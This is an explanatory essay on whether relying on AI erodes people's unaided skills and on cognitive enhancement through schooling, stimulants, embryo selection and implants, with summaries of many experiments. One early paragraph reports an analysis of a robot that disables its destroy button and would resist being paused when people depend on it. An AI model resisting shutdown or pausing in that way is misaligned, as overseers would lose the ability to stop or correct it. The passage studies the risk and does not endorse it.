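With eight goals and one goal satisfied per outcome, a success rate of 90% guarantees about 2.25 bits, and a rate of 50% only about 0.6. A rate of 12.5%, which chance would produce, guarantees nothing. A developer could estimate these quantities from usage logs if someone recorded what each user was trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose this for systems in use, but one could also collect the same figures on days when the system is off. Benchmarks such as HumanAgencyBench, by contrast, grade how AI models behave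 towards users, which is only indirect evidence of what happens to users' abilities.

Developers would be wrong to design AI systems to maximise a score for people's unaided skill. London and Heidari give the example of an older woman in the early stages of cognitive decline, who may stay in her own home because an AI system plans her meals and shopping. Her unaided score is falling because of her illness, and if the system withheld help to slow the fall, she might lose the independence it was meant to protect. Developers could more sensibly use the score as a check, and first try to improve it by changing the kind of help they offer, as designers of tutoring systems do when they provide hints before answers.

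People's ability to manage without an AI also helps keep it under control. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that controls two buttons, a pause button and a destroy button. It usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use that button too often or to lose too much power while the robot is paused. So the more people depend on the robot, the more reason it has to stop them from switching it off. Teaching them to manage alone reduces that reason.

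### Who decides which abilities a person should keep?

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want developers to prevent harm and also build AI that actively supports human flourishing. They argue that a system trained only to avoid bad behaviour can be safe without benefiting the people who use it. They also warn that a system built to improve people could contain hidden assumptions about the good life and push everyone towards a narrow set of values in the name of kindness.

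They argue that users and communities should set the aims. One person might want a system that simply follows instructions, while another might choose one that develops her abilities over the long term. They also want many centres of oversight, so that no single company or government decides for everyone.

This is a good answer for abilities that matter mainly to the person who has them. If someone would rather never cook again, using a machine to make her practise treats her like a child. London and Heidari's distinction between having an opportunity and having to use it supports this. They hold, for example, that society owes people the real freedom to rest but may not force a person who loves her job to take time off. A developer could likewise keep lessons available and let users ignore them. But the developer still has to choose a default for users who express no preference, and those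 who stick with it would in effect let the company decide which skills they keep.

Individual choice works less well for abilities that other people rely on than for ones like a shopper's arithmetic, where a lack of skill mostly harms the shopper herself. Each resident of a town may reasonably decline to learn how the waterworks run, but if everyone declines, nobody can tell when the machine is running them badly. Asking each user what she wants doesn't solve this, for the same reason it doesn't prevent knowledge collapse in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. The town could pay a few experts, much as Robbins proposes, but residents would have to decide together which skills are worth paying for. Some abilities also can't be left to specialists. If hardly any voters in a country can follow a budget, for example, hiring accountants won't fix the problem.

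## The case for enhancing human minds

Cognitive enhancement is appealing partly because it would help people understand things like government budgets, so that voters would have less need of experts or a machine to explain them. A person would also keep her improved memory if she lost access to even a well-designed assistant.

The case depends heavily on the size of the effects, because a method that adds two IQ points won't free anyone from needing a manager. (Test designers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115.)

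### Why enhance people at all?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, define enhancement as amplifying or extending the core capacities of the mind, such as attention, memory and reasoning. Their definition covers "internal or external" systems, so a search engine counts as an enhancement. Anyone who wants people to manage without machines needs a narrower definition that covers only changes to the people themselves.

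Bostrom and Sandberg argue that people already enhance their minds, mostly in mundane ways such as school, exercise and coffee, and that regulators have no good reason to treat newer methods so differently. Learning to read changes the brain, as a drug does, and often more permanently. Education also carries risks, since it can produce fanatics and skilled rationalisers, and schools impose it on children too young to consent. A rule that medicine should only cure disease doesn't help much, because someone with a naturally poor memory may remember less than someone with early Alzheimer's, yet a drug would count as enhancement for the first and therapy for the second. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest letting adults weigh the medical risks for themselves, as they already do with cosmetic surgery.

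They also ask whether depending on outside support makes a life less worth living, and remark that if it does, agriculture may have been a great mistake. This is a fair reply to people who think all dependence is bad. It is less useful to someone who wants enhancement in order to escape dependence, because a person who needs a pill every morning depends on its manufacturer.

Bostrom and Sandberg admit that many enhancement methods have small effects and that many will disappoint. Because there are so many methods, though, they think it very unlikely that all of them are ineffective. They are probably right, but people who hope to do without an AI manager need large effects.

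### Researchers who can tell when they are wrong

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose enhancing researchers so that they can solve the alignment problem. This is the problem of ensuring that an AI far more intelligent than people reliably pursues goals that people would endorse.

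Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI alignment problem is solvable, but only by people who can tell a solution from something that merely feels like one. Alchemists sincerely believed they were close to making gold. Chemistry still developed despite their mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a comparable mistake about superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Many AI researchers hope to hand the problem to AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer.

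Humans, by contrast, come "pre-aligned". A modestly smarter person would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two smarter than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from faint evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious.

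They say governments would have to shut down frontier AI development first, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades, too long to win a race. They consider it very uncertain whether the plan would work, but present it as the most promising of several options that deserve investment.

The claim about motives is plausible for small enhancements. The claim about judgement is weaker, because intelligence also helps people defend mistakes. Einstein's example shows that a genius can be right on little evidence, but not that geniuses reliably know when they are wrong. The plan also needs people more able than anyone who has ever lived, so it depends heavily on the effects of existing methods.

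### Schooling

Schooling has the best evidence of any method for enhancing human minds. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people. They found that an extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points, according to the summary in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*.

The range is wide partly because researchers can't order children to leave school at random and have to use substitutes for an experiment. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect of higher education on intelligence* lists the three average estimates:

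| Extra year of education | Estimated gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Starting school a year earlier | 5.23 |
| A further year of basic education | 2.06 |
| A further year of higher education | 1.20 |

The estimate for starting school earlier compares children born just before and just after the cutoff date for school entry. They are almost the same age, but one group has had an extra year of school. The estimate for higher education is less reliable because people choose whether to go to university. Researchers compare people with similar earlier test scores, but a single test measures ability imperfectly. Those who went to university may already have been more able, and the true effect of higher education could be zero.

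A Norwegian reform provides unusually good evidence because different areas adopted it at essentially random times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. In a sample of over 100,000 men, each extra year of schooling raised IQ by 3.7 points on average. The men took the test at 19, on entering military service, so the gain had outlasted their compulsory schooling, as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff would expect of a boost.

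These gains may partly reflect practice at what IQ tests measure. Bostrom and Sandberg distinguish *crystallised* intelligence, which includes learned knowledge and methods, from *fluid* intelligence, the general ability to solve problems, which they consider harder to raise. But Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, found that schooling improved both, as well as working memory, in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Two years of school had a larger effect than the genetic differences between the children that a DNA-based score could measure.

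What schools teach may matter more than gains in IQ for people who want to run their own lives. Bostrom and Sandberg call much of it "mental software", methods that make a class of problems easier. A couple who had learned how interest compounds would be better prepared to manage their credit card than a couple who had gained two IQ points but never heard of compounding.

Most rich countries have already gained much of what schooling can offer. Where teenagers stay in school until 16 or 18, most of the years a government could still add are in higher education, for which the evidence is weakest.

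### Stimulants

Students and office workers take prescription stimulants to try to think better. The usual drugs are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), amphetamines and modafinil. The first two increase the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemical messengers involved in motivation and attention. Researchers understand less about how modafinil works.

The average effects are modest and vary by drug. A meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues, summarised in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, found that methylphenidate helped memory somewhat but did not significantly improve attention or executive function, which includes planning and self-control. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that methylphenidate and amphetamine help learning mainly when people have to recall material after a delay, which suggests that the drugs affect how the brain stores memories. For modafinil,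 by contrast, *Pills or Push-Ups?* reports consistent improvements in attention, but a review of 31 trials found no significant change in memory. Modafinil also seems to help weak performers more than strong ones, and it may impair creative and flexible thinking.

Most of these trials used simple tests, whereas managing one's own life involves weighing many options. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues therefore gave 40 adults a harder task. They had to choose from a set of items, each with a weight and a value, to find the most valuable combination within a knapsack's weight limit. Choosing what to buy on a fixed budget has the same structure. Each participant came in four times, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, without knowing which.

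The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem, and on dextroamphetamine about 19 seconds longer. They also moved more items in and out of the knapsack. (The increases on modafinil were too small to rule out chance.) But on all three drugs, each move added less value than on the placebo. The chance of finding the best combination didn't change significantly, and the average value of the knapsacks fell slightly. Bowman and colleagues found that people's first full knapsacks were more haphazard, which suggests that they searched less systematically.

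People whose moves were unusually productive on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who had been below average tended to rise above it. This reversal is less certain than the average effects. It is hard to explain why people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, and vice versa, when the two drugs act in similar ways. The trial tested single doses at the high end of clinical practice, so it can't show what months of studying on a lower dose would do. It does show that greater effort is poor evidence of better thinking, and someone who takes a stimulant may easily confuse the two.

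Other ways of changing the brain can also improve one ability while impairing another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh passed weak electric currents through people's skulls. Stimulating one area helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic, and stimulating another area did the reverse. Bostrom and Sandberg mention that mice genetically modified to remember better also became more sensitive to certain kinds of pain.

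### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted. This changes which child is born, whereas a drug or a school makes an existing person more able.

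Sellers can easily make the benefit look larger than it is, for example by comparing a very high-scoring embryo with a very low-scoring one. Turley and colleagues (2021) argue that parents should look at the *expected gain*, which is the average difference between choosing the top-scoring embryo and choosing one at random. It is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{expected gain} = \sigma \times r \times m_n .$$

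Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the genetic part of IQ among one couple's embryos, $r$ is the correlation between the score and that genetic part, and $m_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws, $m_n$ is about 1.54.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, took $\sigma$ to be 7.5 points. That is the value one gets if genes account for half the variance in IQ and a couple's embryos have half the genetic variance of the population, since $15 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 7.5$. With a perfect predictor ($r = 1$) and ten embryos, the gain is

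$$7.5 \times 1 \times 1.54 \approx 11.5 \text{ points}.$$

Real predictors are much less accurate. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, combined the two best public predictors, one for intelligence and one for years of schooling, and tested them on about 10,000 white British twins. The combined score predicted almost nothing in infancy but explained 12% of the variance in cognitive ability by early adulthood. If genes account for 50% of the variance, the score captures 0.12/0.5 = 24% of the genetic part, so $r = \sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.49$. The gain from ten embryos is then

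$$7.5 \times 0.49 \times 1.54 \approx 5.7 \text{ points}.$$

The assumption that genes account for half the variance cancels out here, because a higher share would raise $\sigma$ and lower $r$ by the same factor.

Even this is probably too high. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* explains that a score predicts differences between strangers partly because it reflects differences between families. Parents who pass on favourable variants may also provide a favourable home, for instance. Siblings share a home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help parents choose between embryos. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the score's correlation with IQ is a quarter weaker between siblings than between strangers.

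| Embryos | $m_n$ | Perfect predictor | 12% predictor | 12% predictor, a quarter weaker between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 14.0 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 6.9 |

The predictors have improved. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, expected a gain of only about 2.5 points. Lin and Plomin cite a much smaller study in which a score explained 18% of the variance at age 16. That would give a gain of 6.9 points from ten embryos, before accounting for any loss of accuracy when the score is used to compare siblings. One company that sells embryo tests reports a better score than the public ones, but it has withheld the scoring method, so outsiders can't verify the figure.

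Polygenic scores may not keep improving for long. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev estimates from a large study of siblings that choosing among ten embryos with the best possible score would gain about 6 IQ points. He notes that when someone retakes an IQ test after 30 days, the two results differ by 8 points on average. He also considers ten healthy embryos an optimistic number.

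A gain of 5.7 IQ points would make little difference to any one family. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the chosen child would score higher than a randomly chosen sibling only about 65% of the time. The effect on a whole population could be more noticeable. If every couple selected the best of ten embryos and their children gained 5.7 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 270. Shulman and Bostrom expect significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, with larger ones possible over several generations.

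Embryo selection fits Bostrom and Sandberg's general case for enhancement better than it fits the plan to enhance alignment researchers. It could produce many more people as able as today's good scientists, but a single round would not reliably produce anyone more able than von Neumann. The children would also need decades to grow up.

The side effects of choosing embryos by genetic score are largely unknown. Gusev cites an analysis of British data in which the variants that seemed to raise people's own cognitive scores tended to go with lower scores in their children when the children hadn't inherited them. He doubts that the variants have opposite effects in parents and children, and suspects hidden distortions in the data. Either way, researchers don't fully understand what the genetic scores measure. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer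 risk, advises against routinely choosing embryos by these scores alone, partly because nobody knows the long-term effects on children's health.

Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, reports that providers already sell parents help with picking "intelligent" embryos. He recommends that governments consider prohibiting polygenic selection, though they might eventually allow it for serious diseases that appear late in life.

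### Devices connected to the brain

Brain-computer interfaces record brain activity and translate it into commands for a machine, and some also send signals back. So far they have mostly succeeded in restoring functions that people had lost. When Bostrom and Sandberg wrote, cochlear implants were already in wide use, and a severely paralysed patient could move a computer cursor with a single electrode in the brain. Implants have since let some paralysed people produce text and synthetic speech.

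These achievements are weak evidence for enhancement, because the devices bring people closer to ordinary ability. A cursor controlled by thought greatly helps someone who can't move her hands but adds almost nothing for someone who can. Bostrom and Sandberg describe a healthy volunteer who used an implant to control a robotic arm, but they think healthy people could do much the same more cheaply, safely and effectively with their eyes, fingers or voice.

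An implant would be an enhancement if it let a healthy person remember or reason better than she otherwise could. There is no established effect size for this to compare with the figures for schooling or embryo selection. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that the digital part of an implant could in principle connect to the internet or to any other software. But if a connected AI system did the reasoning, the implant would raise the user's capability without raising her skill, much as a phone does. If she lost the connection, she would be no more able than she was before the implant.

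### Smarter but no better

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu argued that using drugs or genetic engineering to make people smarter could be dangerous in itself. *The perils of failing to enhance* (Fenton, 2010) summarises their argument. Such enhancement would speed up science, which would give a morally corrupt minority more effective ways to do harm. Because a few people could destroy what everyone else has built, Persson and Savulescu considered it urgent to improve people's motives first. If safe ways of doing so are a long way off, that is at least one reason to oppose making people smarter in the meantime.

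If every couple in a country of 60 million people selected embryos for intelligence, the number of people with an IQ above 145 would eventually rise from about 81,000 to about 222,000. If one in 50,000 of them were willing to release an engineered disease (an invented fraction), the expected number of such people would rise from 1.6 to 4.4. The country would also gain about 141,000 highly able people who could work on vaccines, but they would have to stop every attack.

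It's not clear why the argument should apply only to drugs and genes. If the danger comes from faster science, it shouldn't matter whether a scientist's ability comes from a pill or a good school, and there is better evidence that schooling raises IQ than that any pill does. Persson and Savulescu could reply that schools also teach children how to treat other people. That reply holds only if the moral teaching works, and most of the corrupt minority they worry about also went to school.

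John Harris objects that holding back cognitive enhancement would delay progress that saves lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that it would delay moral enhancement, which needs a great deal of science that doesn't exist yet. Fenton makes a similar point, and thinks Persson and Savulescu overstate the risks and undervalue the benefits. These replies show that waiting would do harm, including to Persson and Savulescu's own project, but not that this harm outweighs the risk of a catastrophe. Smarter scientists might learn to build weapons before they learn to improve anyone's motives.

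*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* questions whether the two kinds of enhancement can be separated. It argues that anyone who aims to make a person flourish cognitively must also aim at certain moral goods. This is plausible for education, since a student who can't be honest about her mistakes won't learn much. It is less convincing for stimulants or embryo selection, where a doctor could raise someone's test scores without considering her character.

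Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this objection because they want to enhance a small group of researchers rather than a whole population. They accept that such a group might try to seize power, but consider the problem manageable if its members start out visibly altruistic, become smarter only slowly, and work in an institution with well-designed incentives. This requires choosing people whose character others can already observe, which rules out embryos. Parents could select embryos for intelligence and a project could later recruit the adults who turned out kind, but the unkind ones would be just as intelligent. Enhancing adults of known character would avoid this, but the methods that work on adults today are mostly stimulants and further study, and neither comes close to making people as intelligent as the plan requires.

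## Does help from AI weaken what people can do alone?

Enhancing people's minds would be more urgent if everyday use of AI were making people less able to do things on their own. Researchers usually test this by letting some people work with an AI system, taking it away, and then comparing them with people who never had it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff use a similar test to tell a boost from a nudge.

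The results are easy to misread because "deskilling" covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it. People who do worse than a comparison group may not have lost any skill, since the comparison group may have improved with practice. Comparing students' homework with their exams is even less informative. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports much higher scores on assignments where students could use AI than on supervised exams, but notes that assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing.

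### Fractions with and without a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The assistant had every solution, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". It then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. On those three, those who had started with the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

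The gap between the groups in the first experiment is probably larger than the true effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could still pass that test by copying from the AI. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost many more of its weakest members. In the worst case, where everyone excluded would have scored zero on the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%, so the experiment proves little by itself.

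The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The exclusion rates were then similar (12% and 13%), and the gap was smaller, at 71% versus 77%. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions, the figures were 76% and 89%.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that people who had used AI gave up more often. But in the second experiment, the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could be due to chance. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in correct answers in each experiment. The rest must come from wrong answers on problems they attempted.

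At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% |
| Hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% |
| Didn't use it | 37 | 89% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% |

People chose how to use the AI, so the 12-point loss among those who asked for answers, and the almost zero loss among those who asked for hints, may not be due to the kind of help they got. Those who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the group that never had it. They can't have learned fractions from a chatbot they didn't use, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the easy problems didn't differ significantly.

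Chance decided who got the AI, so without it the AI group should have averaged about 77%, like the other group. If the people who asked for hints or ignored the AI would have scored the same without it, those who asked for answers would have averaged about 75%. They scored 65%, so on this assumption getting answers lowered their scores by about 10 points. This rough correction leaves most of the apparent loss, but it would change if hints also had an effect.

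Lack of practice is a more likely explanation for these results than forgetting, because people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just done a dozen problems themselves, seeing the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while many of those with AI had done hardly any. Liu and colleagues suggest two other causes. Quick answers may make unaided work feel slower than it should, and people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they can do. Their experiments don't separate these causes from lack of practice.

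A newer trial, run in August 2026, found a smaller difference. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 adults in Britain practise on ten fraction problems and then take a six-problem test alone. Some practised with an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if asked. They scored 62% on the test, against 65% for people who had practised without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

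This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' findings. Based on the averages and spreads that Maier and colleagues report, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5, which includes the 6-point loss in Liu's second experiment. But Maier and colleagues' setup probably made a loss less likely, because fewer than 40% of users ever asked for a complete answer, and users knew from the start that the test would measure what they could do alone.

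Maier and colleagues also tried two ways of discouraging people from asking for answers. Some participants got a short note after each problem describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. The notes roughly halved the odds of requesting an answer, and people who received them averaged about 65% on the test, compared with 60% for AI users who didn't. The evidence for that improvement is weak, because the difference is statistically significant in a one-sided test but its 95% interval just includes no effect.

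People who received points used the assistant less, but their test scores didn't improve, and the group that received only the points had the lowest average (58%). They may have avoided useful explanations along with the answers, although explanations still earned full points.

### A chatbot that holds back the answer

The best evidence on answers versus guidance comes from a school experiment, because it randomly assigned students to different kinds of help. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied maths students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms practised in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group had only textbooks and notes, another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor. Knowledge at Wharton reports that GPT Tutor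 used input from teachers and guided students with hints instead of giving answers directly.

During practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than those with only textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. On an exam taken without help, the GPT Tutor students did about as well as the textbook group, but the GPT Base students did 17% worse.

Guidance therefore prevented the harm, but the tutor didn't raise exam scores, even though it more than doubled performance in practice. A company that judged the chatbots by how well students did while using them would have wrongly concluded that both taught students well. The experiment can't show which feature of the tutor mattered, because the tutor both held back answers and drew on teachers' knowledge of the problems.

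Hints from AI can help people learn more than they would with no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho, 2024) assigned 274 people to practise maths with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. People with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than people with none, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people with tutors' hints. Bastani and colleagues found no gain, perhaps partly because their comparison group had textbooks and notes and so was harder to outperform than a group with no hints.

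Maier and colleagues note that earlier research found that guided tutors can discourage weaker students and make them rely on the system more by withholding answers, and that users get around the restrictions when an ordinary chatbot is available. Classroom supervision limits these workarounds, but a student at home can keep the tutor open in one window and get the answer in another.

### Programmers learning something new

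School maths might be a special case, because students often care more about finishing an exercise than learning from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers instead. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library for making programs do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

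The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of the total.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI didn't. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. That makes sense, because the people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them alone.

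These programmers were new to Trio but not to programming. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so years of coding didn't obviously protect people learning something new.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups:

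| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
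| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

AI users in these groups averaged about 51%, so the people without AI scored around 66%. The seven who asked only about concepts therefore did about as well as people who had no AI. The two people at the bottom of the table did better, but two people are too few to support a conclusion. As in Liu's second experiment, users chose their own approach, so careful programmers may simply ask better questions.

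Most surprisingly, the people who had the AI fix their code were the slowest and learned the least, although they asked it more questions than most. How much someone interacts with an AI is evidently a poor guide to how much they are learning.

Participants in online experiments may use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stern warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help. If some did, the reported scores measure unaided skill less accurately than they appear to, and it is hard to say whether this would widen or narrow the gap.

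### Students across the United States

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of records of ordinary use from ALEKS, a large platform that teaches and tests mathematics. They couldn't see who used AI, so they compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but a graph problem requires reading a plot and moving things around on the screen.

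After ChatGPT's release, college students spent steadily less time on word problems relative to graph problems, with the drop reaching 27% over eleven quarters. The drop was 31% for high school students and 9% for middle school students, while ten-year-olds showed no detectable change. In a separate set of placement tests for college students, the relative drop appeared only when students were unsupervised. Chatbots very likely account for much of the change, since students who had become better at word problems would have been faster under supervision too.

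The evidence on learning is weaker. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters. A student who would once have had a 70% chance of answering correctly would now have a chance of about 64%. This estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and its 95% interval runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students looked up the answers.

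Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only the use of AI explains both results. A combination of causes could also do it. If students' reading had got worse since the pandemic, for example, they would do worse on supervised word problems, and chatbots would still raise their unsupervised scores. The students whose study times fell also aren't the same students who took the placement tests, so nobody has shown that those who used AI were the ones who learned less. (Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS. They disclose this, and it isn't obvious that the result flatters the platform.)

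*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts training for an elite skill practise differently from earlier ones, in a way that resembles practice with AI. Established users had not changed their habits in the same way. This pattern would fit with AI mainly affecting people who are still learning, but the paper does not claim that AI caused the change.

### Doctors who already had the skill

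So far, the people who did worse had mostly missed a chance to learn, but a study of colonoscopies raises the possibility that experts lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced endoscopists performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI system that helps spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

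If the AI caused this, the harm is serious, because a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But the study compared two periods and didn't assign anyone at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists several objections. The patients differed between the periods in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers didn't report how long the endoscopists spent looking as they withdrew the scope. Only nineteen endoscopists took part. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly.

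Another objection comes from a randomized trial by Ladabaum and colleagues, which had found that AI of the same kind didn't help doctors find more adenomas. Doctors could still have relied on a tool that didn't help them, but the finding makes it harder to argue that they lost skill because the machine did the job better. The study that suggested a loss of skill justifies running a trial, but it is weak evidence for a claim about experts in general.

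### People who kept their gains

The best-known counterexample comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 agents at a software company as it gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced ones gained the most. When the assistant stopped working, agents still handled chats faster than they had before they ever used it, and the gains were larger for agents who had used it longer.

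An outage is much like an experiment that takes the chatbot away, and in this case people kept the skill. The outage wasn't randomized, and speed is only part of good service. But the data come from people doing their real jobs, often after months of using the chatbot, which isn't true of any of the short experiments.

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, and professional players soon began to study with similar programs. Shin and colleagues used such a program to judge millions of moves that professionals had made since 1950 (*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, 2023). After superhuman programs appeared, professionals played markedly better moves and tried more moves that nobody had recorded before.

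Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings that the programs favour. Other things also changed after 2016, and a comparison over time can't rule them out as causes. But players chose these moves on their own, in tournaments that ban computer help. At the least, the arrival of a machine that plays far better than any person didn't make the leading experts worse.

Learning gains from AI can also last longer than an afternoon. In a supervised experiment, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those allowed to use it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and the gain was still there a week later. They used the AI mostly to explain difficult concepts, and only 16% had it draft their answers.

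Sometimes help from AI has no lasting effect on what people can do alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who found that AI helped people while they had it and left them neither better nor worse afterwards. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training, who could do data science with AI but didn't gain the skill to do it after they lost access. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which fits well because taking one off leaves a person no weaker than before.

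### Why the results differ

The type of help seems to matter most. People tend to learn less when the AI does the part of the task that would have taught them something. This is the only explanation with strong evidence from a randomized experiment, Bastani's comparison of two chatbots.

Several newer experiments fit the pattern, though less conclusively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. However, people who were struggling would also have asked more, so the help may not have caused the difference. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tested AI advice in a game scored by how many discs a player holds. The advice improved play while people had it but had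 no reliable benefit afterwards. Players who explained their reasoning to the AI on at least 40% of their turns did better when they later played alone, averaging 1.78 more discs per game than people who had never had advice, but they may have been more thoughtful players from the start.

The customer service agents and the Go players also show that giving someone an answer isn't always harmful. The customer service assistant suggested complete replies, but agents had to decide whether each reply suited the customer, and then saw how the customer reacted. Go programs show the best move, but a player compares it with her own and can play on to see why hers was worse. In both cases, the answer works as feedback on the person's own judgement. In Liu's experiments, by contrast, people could copy the answer to a fraction problem without attempting the problem.

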